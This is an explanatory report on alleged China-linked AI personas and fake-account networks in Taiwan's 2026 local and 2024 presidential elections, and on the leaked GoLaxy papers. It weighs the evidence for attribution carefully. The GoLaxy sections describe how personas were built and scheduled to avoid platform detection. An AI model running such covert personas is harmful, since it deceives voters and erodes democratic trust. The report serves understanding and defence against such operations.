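# The claim that China used AI personas to sway Taiwan's 2026 local elections

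## Taiwan's local elections and covert influence online

In November 2026 The New York Times reported that social media accounts with AI-made identities were feeding pro-Beijing messages to Taiwanese users ahead of local elections on 28 November. The research came from Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab, a Taipei non-profit that studies Chinese influence operations. The accounts posted about food, animals and celebrities and gradually introduced support for China and unification, according to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's article. In the article's Portuguese edition, *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, Barnes (2026) reported a belief that groups aligned with the Chinese government control the accounts, which is a weaker claim than that the government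 runs them.

### The nine-in-one elections

Taiwanese people call these elections "nine-in-one" because voters fill nine types of local office on a single day. The offices range from mayors and county chiefs to city, county and township councillors and ward chiefs, according to Focus Taiwan's *2026 local elections* (2026). The Central Election Commission announced 11,051 posts and expected about 19.65 million people to be eligible to vote, according to Focus Taiwan's *CEC announces Nov. 28 election of 11,051 local officials* (2026). Taipei Times' *26 Chinese spouses register for November election* (2026) reports that 19,695 candidates registered. Most of the national attention goes to the heads of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties, who serve four-year terms.

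Two parties dominate those 22 races. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) holds the presidency under Lai Ching-te. Beijing calls the DPP separatist and refuses to deal with it. The Kuomintang (KMT), or Nationalist Party, is the main opposition and traditionally favours close ties with China. Its chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing earlier in 2026. A third party, the Taiwan People's Party, stood in some smaller races and backed the KMT's candidate in Taipei. The KMT has tended to do well in local elections. In 2022 the DPP won only five of the 22 localities, according to the Associated Press report *Taiwan holds elections to choose mayors and other local leaders* (Newsday, 2026).

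A dispute over sovereignty underlies the party quarrel. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory but does not govern it, and the elected government in Taipei rejects the claim. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), Bram Wells describes how China has increased pressure short of military attack over a decade, through diplomatic and economic measures and by sending ships and aircraft across the lines around Taiwan's waters and airspace. The pressure continued around the election, when Taiwan's defence ministry counted some 33 sorties by Chinese warplanes toward the island between the Friday before the vote and polling day on Saturday. Beijing has long rejected accusations that it interferes in Taiwanese elections.

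Most candidates campaigned on welfare benefits and other matters of daily life rather than relations with China, and one Taipei voter told the Associated Press that the economy had decided her choice. Observers still treated the elections as a test of Lai's party, the DPP, because the next presidential election is in early 2028. Lai chairs the party, so a bad result could have cost him that post and weakened his case for a second term. The party instead doubled its localities from five to ten, and David Sacks, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026), judged that Lai faced no pressure to step down and was almost certain to run again. The KMT also had reason to look ahead to 2028, since its most viable presidential contender, Lu Shiow-yen, was the outgoing mayor of Taichung.

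Kagan (2026), in *Taiwan's 2026 Nine-in-One Elections*, expected an early indication of party momentum but questioned how much the results would reveal. Sacks warned against treating the elections as a referendum on relations with China, since local issues largely decided the races. This matters when judging the influence claim, because an argument for unification is unlikely to move many voters in a mayoral race if they are thinking about welfare payments. An accusation that the ruling party is corrupt or incompetent is more likely to sway them, and it need not mention China.

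### Puma Shen and the Taipei race

The Taipei mayoralty has a reputation as a springboard to the presidency, as 洪 (2026) noted in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Chen Shui-bian, the only DPP politician to have held the office, was mayor from 1994 to 1998 and later became the first president from the party. The incumbent in 2026 was the KMT's Chiang Wan-an, and few people expected him to struggle. *Ocean current hits Taipei mayoral race* (2026), on the Taiwanese elections blog Frozen Garlic, gave several reasons: the city leans toward the KMT, Chiang was likable and had no major scandal, and the last two KMT mayors to seek re-election had won with 64 and 56 per cent of the vote. The blogger thought Chiang should have landed between those figures, probably nearer the top.

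The DPP's candidate against him was Puma Shen (Shen Pao-yang), a first-term legislator who had entered parliament through the party list and had never run in a district election. *Lawmaker blacklisted by Beijing makes long-shot bid to become Taipei mayor* (Chung, 2026) described Shen as known mainly for being an outspoken civil defence activist. *The man standing up to China in Taiwan's local elections* (Fawcett, 2026) described the 44-year-old associate professor as one of Taiwan's most prominent campaigners on the threat from China. He co-founded the Kuma Academy, which teaches civilians how to prepare for an air raid and gives them basic medical training.

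His campaign for mayor focused instead on urban renewal, more trees and more resources for front-line social workers. It caught on, and supporters took up the name "Ocean Current", a play on his given name. By late November, many polls had him nearly tied with Chiang, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Meet the rising mayoral candidate in Taiwan who's also sanctioned by China* (2026). He lost, but the close race gave anyone who wanted to influence it a reason to try.

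Beijing openly disliked Shen. China's Taiwan Affairs Office put him on its list of "separatists" in October 2024 and sanctioned the Kuma Academy. Police in the Chinese city of Chongqing opened a case against him for "splitting the country". In October 2026, during the campaign, China sanctioned his father's business there, and its main state broadcaster, CCTV, accused Shen of seeking votes deceptively by playing up opposition to China. The same month, Taipei prosecutors indicted four people over monitoring devices on a scooter parked outside his home and issued arrest warrants for two people from Hong Kong whom they accused of being behind the scheme. *Taiwan's elections not about China, but Beijing has a lot to say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, covers most of these episodes. They establish a motive but are not evidence of who ran any particular social media account.

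Shen is also connected to the research. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described him as the founder of Doublethink Lab, one of the study's two partners, in *Mainland spokesperson calls Puma Shen a 'pawn' planted in Taiwan* (2026), an article about a Taiwan Affairs Office spokeswoman's attack on him. Shen told Reuters that China disliked his earlier work, which had tried to draw other countries' attention to Chinese influence operations. Global Times is not a neutral source, and a founder's candidacy does not make a lab's data wrong. But because many of the suspect accounts were attacking Shen's party, his tie to the lab makes confirmation from people with no such tie more valuable.

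### Why Threads matters in Taiwan

Threads, Meta's text-based social network, is popular in Taiwan to a degree rare elsewhere in the world, according to a Washington Post article reported in 徐's *台灣人超愛用Threads！華郵揭全球罕見現象 成中國資訊戰新目標* (2026). Doublethink Lab found that posts from only 100 suspected China-linked accounts on Threads had attracted more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). That is more views than Taiwan has eligible voters, but most voters may not have seen a post, because one heavy user can account for hundreds of views.

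Taiwanese officials told Reuters that Threads' popularity explained the activity they had found there, and that they had not identified similar accounts on Instagram, which Meta also owns. However, the Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab team did find accounts that had started by posting pictures on Instagram before turning political on Threads. The text format probably helps too, because an impostor needs a name, a profile picture and a steady supply of short posts to pass for an ordinary user, and generative AI can produce all of these cheaply.

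### Four terms

A persona is an invented identity, with a name, pictures and a posting history, that someone uses to run a social media account. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) includes a typical example that a Taiwanese official gave Reuters. The operator poses as an ordinary Taiwanese user and shares posts about an everyday interest such as fortune-telling. Later, the operator begins to criticise the government and attack candidates, and finally posts that the supposed user is disappointed and will not bother to vote.

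The broader term "inauthentic account" covers any account whose operator hides who they are or what the account is for, whether a person or a program writes the posts. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a clear example that Meta disclosed in March 2026. A network that originated in China routed its traffic through relay servers in Taiwan to look local, and it promoted pro-Beijing views and criticised the ruling party on several Facebook pages. It also passed itself off as a legitimate advertiser, spending $15,000 in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. As far as Jao could tell, people coordinated this network by hand. An account can also be inauthentic without anyone pretending to be a particular person. For example, the political scientist Chen Fang-yu has described fan pages for sports or films that appear about six months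 before an election and slip in political messages as the vote approaches.

An influence operation is an organised, concealed effort to shape public opinion, and Taiwanese officials often call it "cognitive warfare". CCTV's denunciation of Shen in October was open propaganda rather than an influence operation, because viewers knew whose channel they were watching. The BBC and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter linked China to a network that spread more than 500 fake videos against the DPP over a year. If their account is right, that was an influence operation. Such an operation need not favour any candidate. One security official told Reuters that the aim was often to turn people against each other and put them off voting.

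A content farm is a website that mass-produces articles, often copied or machine-written, for others to share. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told the Straits Times that farms based in China may usually publish on subjects such as health and switch to Chinese political narratives when needed. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reported that Wang had seen the same change of tone just before the 2022 and 2024 elections.

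### Four questions to keep apart

The phrase "Chinese AI accounts swayed the election" contains four separate claims, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others.

The first question is whether an account is fake at all, which depends on concealment by its operator. An investigator has to find signs of that concealment in the account's history and behaviour, because its opinions cannot settle the matter. Real Taiwanese people hold every view that a suspect account might express, including the view that Taiwan should unify with China. Praise for the DPP does not clear an account of suspicion either. When posters celebrating Shen spread across Facebook fan pages in mid-October, Hou Han-ting, a Taipei city councillor from the small New Party, implied that Shen's campaign had paid for them. Hou meant this as a jibe, but some of the experts Chew interviewed also raised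 the possibility of "fake support", in which an operator boosts a candidate for reasons other than helping that candidate win.

Whether AI runs an account is a separate question from whether China is behind it, and an account can combine AI and human work. An AI-made profile picture doesn't show that AI writes the posts. The November research describes accounts that combined AI-generated images with posts by human operators, some of whom seemed to work office hours. Meta's March case shows that a Chinese network can operate without AI, and a Taiwanese prankster acting alone could use a chatbot to run an AI persona with no involvement from China.

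Identifying the operator, which researchers call attribution, is usually harder. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the main intelligence agency, counted more than 2.5 million controversial online messages from China in the first nine months of 2026, about 48 per cent more than a year earlier. But when asked whether the election disinformation that police were handling came from China, Kuo Shih-chieh, deputy head of the National Police Agency, said this was hard to determine because perpetrators use virtual private networks to hide their location. Some of it certainly came from within Taiwan. Police had handled 251 cases by 16 November and referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, to the judicial authorities. Even if an operation is firmly traced to China, the operator might be a state agency, a contractor, or a business or individual acting without orders.

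Counts of accounts, posts and views are poor evidence of an effect on voters, because they measure what the operators produced and how widely it spread. To show that the posts changed votes, a researcher would need to know how people who saw them would have voted, or whether they would have voted at all, had they not seen them. Several of the experts Chew interviewed thought the main danger was instead a slow loss of trust in democracy, which could happen without changing who won any seat, so election results would not reveal it.

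## Fake accounts before the presidential election of January 2024

Much of what investigators described in 2026 had a precedent in the presidential race that ended on 13 January 2024. Lai Ching-te of the DPP won with 40 per cent of the vote, defeating Hou Yu-ih of the KMT and Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party. The two opposition parties had tried to form a joint ticket, but the attempt collapsed in November 2023. Researchers who watched the campaign found large networks of fake accounts, most of them crude, and traced some to China. They also found a burst of AI-made videos in the last weeks.

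### The "Agitate Taiwan" network

In December 2023 Graphika, a company that maps online communities for platforms, universities and human rights groups, exposed an operation that had been running since at least May 2022. Its report *Agitate the Debate* describes more than 800 Facebook profiles, 13 Facebook pages, and a TikTok account and YouTube channel both named "Agitate Taiwan". The TikTok and YouTube accounts posted several videos a day, each with a title card followed by clips from Taiwanese news or talk shows. The Facebook profiles reposted the videos in groups about Taiwanese news and politics.

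The material closely followed domestic news. Videos used an egg shortage and allegations that a kindergarten had drugged toddlers to present the DPP as corrupt and incompetent. The material also targeted Ko. Posts in favour of Hou made up the smallest share.

Graphika based its case that the profiles were fake on how they behaved. They worked in clusters of about a dozen, typically uploading their profile pictures on the same day and publishing identical posts within minutes of each other. Several "checked in" at the same Taiwanese café, apparently to look local, which helped Graphika find more of them. The links they shared were stronger evidence. When someone copies a link to a TikTok video, the address includes a number that, in Graphika's tests, was unique to one user's browsing session. Different Facebook profiles posted links with the same number, so one person had probably copied the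 links for all of them.

Graphika did not name an operator. The best clue to the operator's identity came from the 13 pages, many of which were presented as Taiwanese supermarkets or convenience stores. Some had names meant to spell slang from Taiwanese, a language distinct from Mandarin, in Chinese characters. Whoever set up one page probably meant to call it "The People's Verbal Abuse Diary" but chose characters closer to "The People's Only Diary". Graphika thought such errors cast doubt on the operators' fluency. They are only weak evidence that the operators were outsiders, because a Taiwanese person who writes mainly in Mandarin could make the same mistake.

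Graphika could not tell whether Agitate Taiwan belonged to the operation or was a real user whose videos the network had used. YouTube removed the channel for breaking its rules on spam and deceptive practices. TikTok left Agitate Taiwan's account up and said it had found no evidence that the account was inauthentic, according to Michigan Public's *Fake social media accounts are targeting Taiwan's presidential election* (2023). A few of the network's posts reached the top of Facebook's search results for candidates' names, but Graphika saw little sign that real users responded to them.

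### Spamouflage and "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen"

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, was more willing to point to China. Its report *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), published five days after the vote, identified at least two actors that operated from China. It described one as probably part of Spamouflage, the Chinese Communist Party's largest network of inauthentic accounts. The network's most common story in this campaign was that Lai and his running mate had secretly agreed to buy US$65 billion of American weapons. ASPI found no authoritative report of such a deal.

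ASPI's best evidence for the link was that some of the accounts had taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns against Chinese dissidents and a Chinese virologist. ASPI also noted that the accounts tended to post between 9am and 9pm, which it described as Beijing business hours, but this adds little because Taiwan is in the same time zone.

Shortly before the election, the network began to promote "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a 318-page document that falsely accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. ASPI found from the file's remaining metadata that its author, who is still unknown, had used a Chinese word processor common only in mainland China. *From Taipei to Brussels* (Ferenczy and Lau, 2025), a policy brief with a co-author from Doublethink Lab, pointed to errors throughout the document of the kind that arise when the mainland's simplified characters are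 converted into the traditional ones used in Taiwan. Neither clue proves state involvement, but together they make a Taiwanese author less likely.

The network turned the document into videos in which AI-generated newsreaders read out the allegations. ASPI traced one presenter to software from D-ID, an American company, and another video to an app from the Chinese company Mobvoi. It counted at least 490 videos on YouTube between 4 and 10 January. In *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, Butler (2024), of Google's threat analysis team, put the total at thousands of videos and comments. Butler called the network Dragonbridge, Google's name for Spamouflage, and described this as its largest campaign with generative AI up to that time. Ferenczy and Lau mention just over 20 versions of the videos, so many of the uploads were presumably near-copies.

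Butler reported that the videos got practically no engagement from genuine users, which was normal for the Dragonbridge network. Of the more than 57,000 Dragonbridge channels that YouTube disabled in 2023, 80 per cent had no subscribers, and most of the comments on the network's videos came from its own accounts.

Microsoft tracked the same network under a third name, Storm-1376. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* says this was the first time its analysts had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. It describes audio clips, posted on election day, in which Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, appeared to endorse one of the candidates. Gou had dropped out of the race in November and endorsed nobody. The clips were probably deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered material that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. YouTube acted against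 the clips before many people had heard them.

In all these cases, AI generated the content of a post. The newsreaders were characters in a video and, unlike the personas of 2026, were not presented as the owners of the accounts that uploaded it.

### Supposed leaks and a false paternity test

The other actor that ASPI described relied on forged or supposedly secret documents. On 17 December 2023 an anonymous user of BreachForums, a forum for hackers, posted supposedly leaked Taiwanese government papers. According to one of them, military intelligence had paid for a podcast as part of a media war against China. On 7 January another user posted a DNA test purporting to show that Lai had an illegitimate child. ASPI agreed with Radio Free Asia's fact-checkers that the test was probably fake, because its columns of figures were misaligned and the box for the laboratory's interpretation contained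 no conclusion.

Inauthentic accounts mentioned the supposed son nearly 20,000 times, more than 13,000 of them on the day before the vote. Unlike the newsreader videos, this story spread beyond the network that promoted it. It reached real people with their own audiences, who could spread a forgery further than thousands of fake accounts could. Hung, Fu and colleagues write in *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* that the China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported the allegation and a KMT candidate for the legislature referred to it in public.

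ASPI connected these accounts to China through their overlap with a known network. Almost all of those on X had reposted an account that Meta had already identified as part of that network, which was based in China. Like the network, they posed as Indian citizens and criticised India's government, mainly to users in the state of Manipur. One used a photograph stolen from an engineer in Nepal, and its only post in Chinese was about Lai's DNA test. The overlap makes a common operator likely, and ASPI claimed no more than that. It does not show which Chinese organisation the operator was. Papers leaked in 2025 raised another possibility, because in them the Beijing company GoLaxy claimed to have worked on the same election.

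### What Taiwan AI Labs counted

Reports on individual networks do not show how much of the whole conversation came from fake accounts. Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation, tried to measure this each week on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and PTT, a Taiwanese discussion board similar to Reddit. The lab had government backing, according to Focus Taiwan's *'Troll groups' use missile alert debacle to influence election* (2024). For the week from 30 December to 6 January, the lab's *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) attributes 41,733 of 2,232,393 comments, or 1.87 per cent, to 3,495 "troll accounts". A second tally in the report, which covers fewer news events, gives 2.4 per cent. Hung and colleagues cite the lab's figure of 1.62 per cent for the whole period from January 2023 to the eve of the election.

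Individual pages differed widely from the average. Troll accounts wrote about 21 per cent of the comments on President Tsai's Facebook page that week and 7 per cent of those on Lai's, but less than 2 per cent on Hou's.

The lab grouped accounts that had started at around the same time and posted matching content, according to *'Troll' accounts taking cues from China state-affiliated media* (Chung, 2023). Hung and colleagues add that accounts in a group pushed the same narratives about the same people during the same hours. To compare wording, the lab used cosine similarity, a standard technique that converts each text into a list of numbers and calculates how closely two lists point in the same direction.

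This procedure does not determine who runs an account or whether AI writes its comments. The most active troll group on YouTube in one week of December favoured the DPP or attacked its opponents. On Facebook, the group that shared the most links had 575 accounts and mainly spread criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. The 1.87 per cent is therefore not an estimate of China's share of the comments. China's share could be lower, because the figure includes Taiwanese partisans who paste the same slogans, or higher, because the method would tend to miss an account that wrote original posts on its own schedule.

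In a separate step, the lab looked for Chinese influence by comparing each group's narratives with those of Chinese state media. Two of the groups most active on Facebook had similarity scores of 42.6 and 37.2 per cent. These scores suggest Chinese influence, but state media could have borrowed from the groups instead. On 2 January the KMT held a press conference about DPP members who owned shares in a vaccine company. Troll groups on PTT took up the subject, and Chinese state media followed a day later.

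Location data was also inconclusive. PTT records each user's internet address, and *US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election*, a peer-reviewed study, identified a tight cluster of users there who kept commenting on the same posts. Their activity jumped at 10am Taipei time. Accounts with American addresses also commented most at the same hours as Taiwanese users, so the researchers suspected that some were hiding their real location and warned against attributing interference based on addresses alone.

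### AI beside ordinary editing

In *Seeing is not believing*, written for the Taiwan FactCheck Center on 25 December 2023, Li (2023) reported that deepfakes about the election were still relatively few. Most false video and audio were "cheap fakes", made by photoshopping a picture or reposting old footage with a misleading caption. One example was a video about rigged vote counting that had circulated in previous elections and reappeared with slightly different text.

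Li examined three probable deepfakes. In one, someone had cut the word "not" from real footage of Lai, so that he seemed to say that the opposition parties represented mainstream opinion. AI may have altered the voice, but the cut, which reversed his meaning, was ordinary editing. Another showed Xi Jinping commenting on the election. One of the first accounts to post it regularly mocked Xi, and the video seems to have begun as a joke before other users passed it off as a sign of his support for opposition candidates.

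Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, acknowledged that more AI material appeared in the final month. One clip combined footage of an American congressman from a 2022 interview about Ukraine with a synthetic voice, so that he appeared to endorse Lai. The center's staff tested readily available software and found that they could make a good-quality AI film in under half an hour. Even so, the amount in circulation seems to have been modest. Taiwan AI Labs examined the 200 videos that coordinated Facebook groups had shared most and suspected that AI had generated seven of them (3.5 per cent).

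Doublethink Lab put more weight on AI and concluded that AI-made video had become popular during the campaign. The two views are compatible if AI made videos cheaper to produce without making them more persuasive. The rumours that caused the most trouble after the vote were about fraud at polling stations. Hung and colleagues describe how internet celebrities spread them, in one case with a 16-minute video of volunteers challenging election staff. In *Fabricating the Facts*, which draws on interviews with Taiwanese fact-checkers and analysts, Schneider (2026) still found that AI was not a major factor, because low-tech methods continued to work.

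### Accounts without a past

The accounts that spread the AI videos had almost no history. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found 101 accounts that spread a video in which an AI-generated host claimed that Lai had mistresses. Of these, 98 had first posted between September and December 2022, and nearly all had posted almost nothing else. The few that had posted more had copied their pictures, comments and hashtags from other accounts. Taiwan AI Labs found that most of the YouTube channels behind the "Secret History" were created between 5 and 8 January 2024 and carried no other videos.

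The profiles in the network Graphika identified were more elaborate and listed Taiwanese schools and employers, but a stolen photograph and a shared café visit are not enough to make a full persona. Ferenczy and Lau describe accounts on X that claimed to be Taiwanese but wrote in simplified characters, which a Taiwanese reader would notice at once.

Some fake accounts had moved from harmless posts to political ones before 2026. *New Variants of COVID-19 Disinformation in Taiwan* (2022), from the American non-profit National Democratic Institute, describes more than 700 fake Facebook accounts that lay dormant or posted bland content in 2021 until they began to spread false stories together. In January 2024, Taiwan AI Labs saw probable fake Facebook pages attract followers with videos and then turn to politics. Neither tactic required operators to maintain an invented personality. The investigations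 of the 2024 race found no network of accounts that each posted consistently for months about one invented person's meals, pets and opinions, convincingly enough to fool a suspicious reader who scrolled through the posts.

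## The GoLaxy documents, August 2025

In August 2025, two researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company known in Chinese as Zhongke Tianji. Its engineers had been trying since about 2020 to build accounts that behaved like particular people, and they hoped to use them in Taiwan, among other places.

### From a link to a public archive

Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon technologist who advises Vanderbilt on national security, was at a conference in April 2025 when a colleague sent him a link. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein checked it for malware and found a collection of files in Mandarin, with technical diagrams and photographs of prominent Americans. He thought it was spam at first, then stayed up pasting passages into a large language model to find out what the files were. He asked Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political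 scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan, for help. Benson was very sceptical and told Goldstein that he did not know what to make of the files and needed more time with them.

He had reason to be careful, since neither man knew the company and anyone can put a forged file online. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the leaker was apparently an employee angry about pay and working conditions. The papers' dull detail is some of the best evidence that they are real. One of them, a software specification from March 2024, has more than 60 pages on such matters as which buttons change colour under the cursor and how many results fit on a page, which a forger trying to embarrass GoLaxy would be unlikely to invent. Real papers can still contain exaggerations, and several of these were written to impress.

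Goldstein and Benson announced the find in a guest essay for The New York Times on 5 August 2025, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). The Times also reviewed the documents for its own news story. On 8 September the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of them. Goldstein and Benson explained on the archive's web page, *The GoLaxy Documents*, that policymakers, journalists and the public should be able to examine the evidence directly. Others have since examined it, and some of their findings are more modest than the first announcement.

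### A company from the Chinese Academy of Sciences

The Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded GoLaxy in 2010. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, traces the company to a software laboratory that the institute set up in 1998, and finds that a public opinion monitoring system already carried the GoLaxy name in 2009. The system's promotional material used the 2008 Sanlu milk powder scandal as an example of a crisis that the system would help officials catch early.

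Officials had good reason to buy such systems, because the Communist Party treats an online outcry as a failure of government, and an outcry can damage their careers. A 2016 central directive made government offices at every level responsible for responding promptly. Propaganda departments, police, courts, hospitals and tax offices became regular customers of what Ohlberg calls the "public sentiment" industry. GoLaxy is one of many firms in the industry, and most of their work is still inside China.

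Benson told The Record that the company employed nearly 1,000 people. By GoLaxy's own count, about 50 of them worked on its propaganda system. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), which draws on corporate records, reports that the institute held 20 per cent of the shares. The largest shareholder was Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker on the US export blacklist. Altogether, government bodies owned almost a third of the company.

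The client list has drawn the most attention of any part of the papers. In a presentation script, GoLaxy claimed that the Ministry of State Security, the military's intelligence bureau and the central government's Hong Kong office were among the bodies already using parts of its system. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes another list, on page 379 of the leak, which includes the Taiwan Affairs Office and Unit 61716, a military unit in Fuzhou responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan.

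These claims have some outside support. Former American officials told The New York Times that US spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. The Wire China identified three customers. Two were party internet offices in Tibet and Qinghai, and the third was called only "A Unit", a label military and intelligence bodies often use to hide their names in procurement records.

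But two other leaked documents cast doubt on whether these clients had bought a propaganda system. In a second script, for leaders of the Academy, GoLaxy's team said that it had so far developed the system without any state project or funding. Its plan for 2021 left identifying "core users" to 2022 and 2023. Most likely, agencies were buying monitoring and analysis, the company's old business, while GoLaxy was still looking for a customer for the part that posted messages abroad. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), a later paper mainly about another Chinese company, says only that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" intelligence and military institutions.

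### How GoPro was meant to work

GoLaxy called its product GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System. Both scripts are undated, but they treat Hong Kong's national security law of June 2020 as recent, so they probably date from that year, about two years before the release of ChatGPT.

GoLaxy claimed to first gather material from eight million sources, including news sites, social networks and messaging services. Software then grouped it by each region's political events that day and estimated where the main media outlets and accounts stood on them. The New York Times found figures of 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese service WeChat and four million posts from X, but only 10,000 from Facebook.

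Next, the system would identify the users who mattered. According to an internal memo on user profiling, the engineers had stored data on about 32 million Twitter accounts and 246 million of their posts. They aimed to profile 200,000 users in Hong Kong by sex, age, occupation, location and education, and had found more than 170,000 accounts that were probably based there. A separate design document adds each account's activity, keywords and favourite topics to the profiles. The memo gives the address of a web page on the company's internal network where staff could search the profiles, which suggests that the tool worked.

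To create a persona, an operator would fill in a nationality, a language, a time zone, interests, a social role and a political leaning. According to a slide deck among the papers, the software would then choose actions to suit that character. It would also treat a new account differently from an old one, or from one that a platform had just released from a security lock. Operators could raise some accounts to last, some to gain influence, and some to serve in a "water army", Chinese slang for commenters who flood a discussion. The deck lists 12 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and the messaging app LINE, but not Threads, which Meta launched in July 2023.

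Ohlberg explains that each persona would post from a single device with a stable internet address and keep to one time zone, so that platforms wouldn't notice it. This avoids some of the mistakes that exposed earlier networks, but it also makes each additional account more expensive.

For the writing stage, the scripts describe software that helped a human author by continuing a sentence, suggesting source material, drafting a long article, or rewording one text in several ways. Rewording would defeat investigators who look for identical posts, but these tools fall far short of a persona that holds a conversation by itself. The Record reported that GoLaxy used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to run its personas. The link to DeepSeek comes from GoLaxy's website, which advertised the model as part of the company's public platform. DeepSeek released that model, R1, in January 2025, but most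 of the leaked papers that carry a date are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. GoLaxy may well have put a modern model into its personas since then, but papers from those years cannot show it.

A central dashboard then scheduled the posts. A page of rules dated 23 November 2020 is among the most convincing evidence in the leak, because it reads like instructions for software that somebody was running. An account could not repeat a message within four hours and had to stay idle for at least five minutes after posting. Likes and follows had to be hours apart because the team had too few internet addresses. But the rules allowed several accounts to publish the same message at once, the pattern that had exposed the network Graphika found in 2023.

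The documents give the least detail on the final stage, measuring the response. GoLaxy promised "scientific" evaluation and feedback. The database design stores each target account's number of followers, posts, reposts and comments alongside the previous day's figures. An operator could learn little more from these numbers than whether an opponent was losing followers.

### Messages for one reader

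In their guest essay, Goldstein and Benson argued that GoLaxy stood out because it tailored content to a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. Goldstein told The Record that in his own work a decade earlier, he would use 10 or 20 variables to sort people into clusters, such as white men in the Midwest in a certain income bracket. In his reading, GoLaxy would instead design a persona for a single target.

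The papers certainly show an ambition to influence people covertly. A long research proposal by GoLaxy lists the analysis of "psychological vulnerability" as a step in choosing targets, and describes messages that would change people's opinions and behaviour without their noticing. Another proposes learning how recommendation systems choose posts for each user, then tricking those systems into delivering the company's content.

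The profiling memo is much less advanced. It lists five basic attributes of the kind Goldstein had used for his clusters, and none is a psychological trait. The engineers also had people's posts and connections, from which they might have inferred more. In one script, the team claimed an initial ability to profile the psychology of groups, which is different from tailoring a message to one person. By the guest essay's own account, the documents contained no specific examples of the conversations it described. The documents therefore show only that GoLaxy planned individual targeting. To find out whether it happened, researchers had to look at real posts, as the Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab team did in 2026.

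### What the company held on Taiwan

Doublethink Lab published its own analysis of the leak in March 2026. The analysis found that GoLaxy's Taiwan database held 170 detailed files on politicians, including President Lai, covering their education, religion, residence and careers. The database also had entries for 75 parties, 1,478 companies, about 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic associations. A "knowledge graph", a network of linked records, connected parties to their leaders, offices and attitudes toward China. A user could search it, for example, for politicians from the DPP and its allies who led campaigns against China in a particular district. Taipei Times (2026) adds that the company had marked about 5,000 important social media accounts as targets.

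The most alarming item is a set of about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan, which came from what the papers call closed sources. GoLaxy could have obtained them without stealing them. The Diplomat's *Mass Data Leaks Sound Alarm About Taiwan’s Cybersecurity* (2023) describes reports since 2020 that more than 20 million such records had leaked, and a hacker had offered a set on the dark web in May 2020. It was unclear whether those records came from an actual breach. Having the records does not show that GoLaxy used them to contact anyone. They would help an operator invent a believable name and address or match an account to a real person, but none of the reports on the GoLaxy leak describes either use.

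Two projects in the papers were closer to an influence campaign. One would go through at least 50,000 news articles and sort the people in them into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 key people in each group. The other called for at least 100 virtual characters who could speak Mandarin, English and Taiwanese in ten or more scripted situations. Taipei Times wrote that GoLaxy had created these characters, but The Online Citizen described them as planned. The Online Citizen's reading seems safer, because "at least 100" sounds like a target, and a company that had already created the characters would probably have given the actual number.

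### The weekly report of December 2023

The clearest evidence of work on a Taiwanese election is a ten-page report that GoLaxy signed on 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential vote. It covers the previous week's news and online discussion. News coverage of the leak put the total at 634,448 items of content, but only 94,791 were articles or posts. The rest were interactions such as likes, comments and views.

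Much of the report could have come from any political consultancy. The analysts thought the KMT's choice of Jaw Shaw-kang, a veteran broadcaster, as its vice-presidential candidate was clever. They worried about a proposal by the party's presidential candidate, Hou Yu-ih, to let Chinese students work in Taiwan, because by their measure only 6 per cent of the reaction was positive. They blamed the DPP for turning people against the proposal.

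The last page goes further, advising "our side" to keep watching the campaign, prepare for a victory by Lai, and mobilise a "net army" against the DPP's claims that the KMT was selling out Taiwan. This advice to intervene covertly in an election contradicts GoLaxy's later statement that it had done no election work. However, the advice is only one sentence long and does not mention GoPro, and it is unclear from the report who received it or whether anyone followed it.

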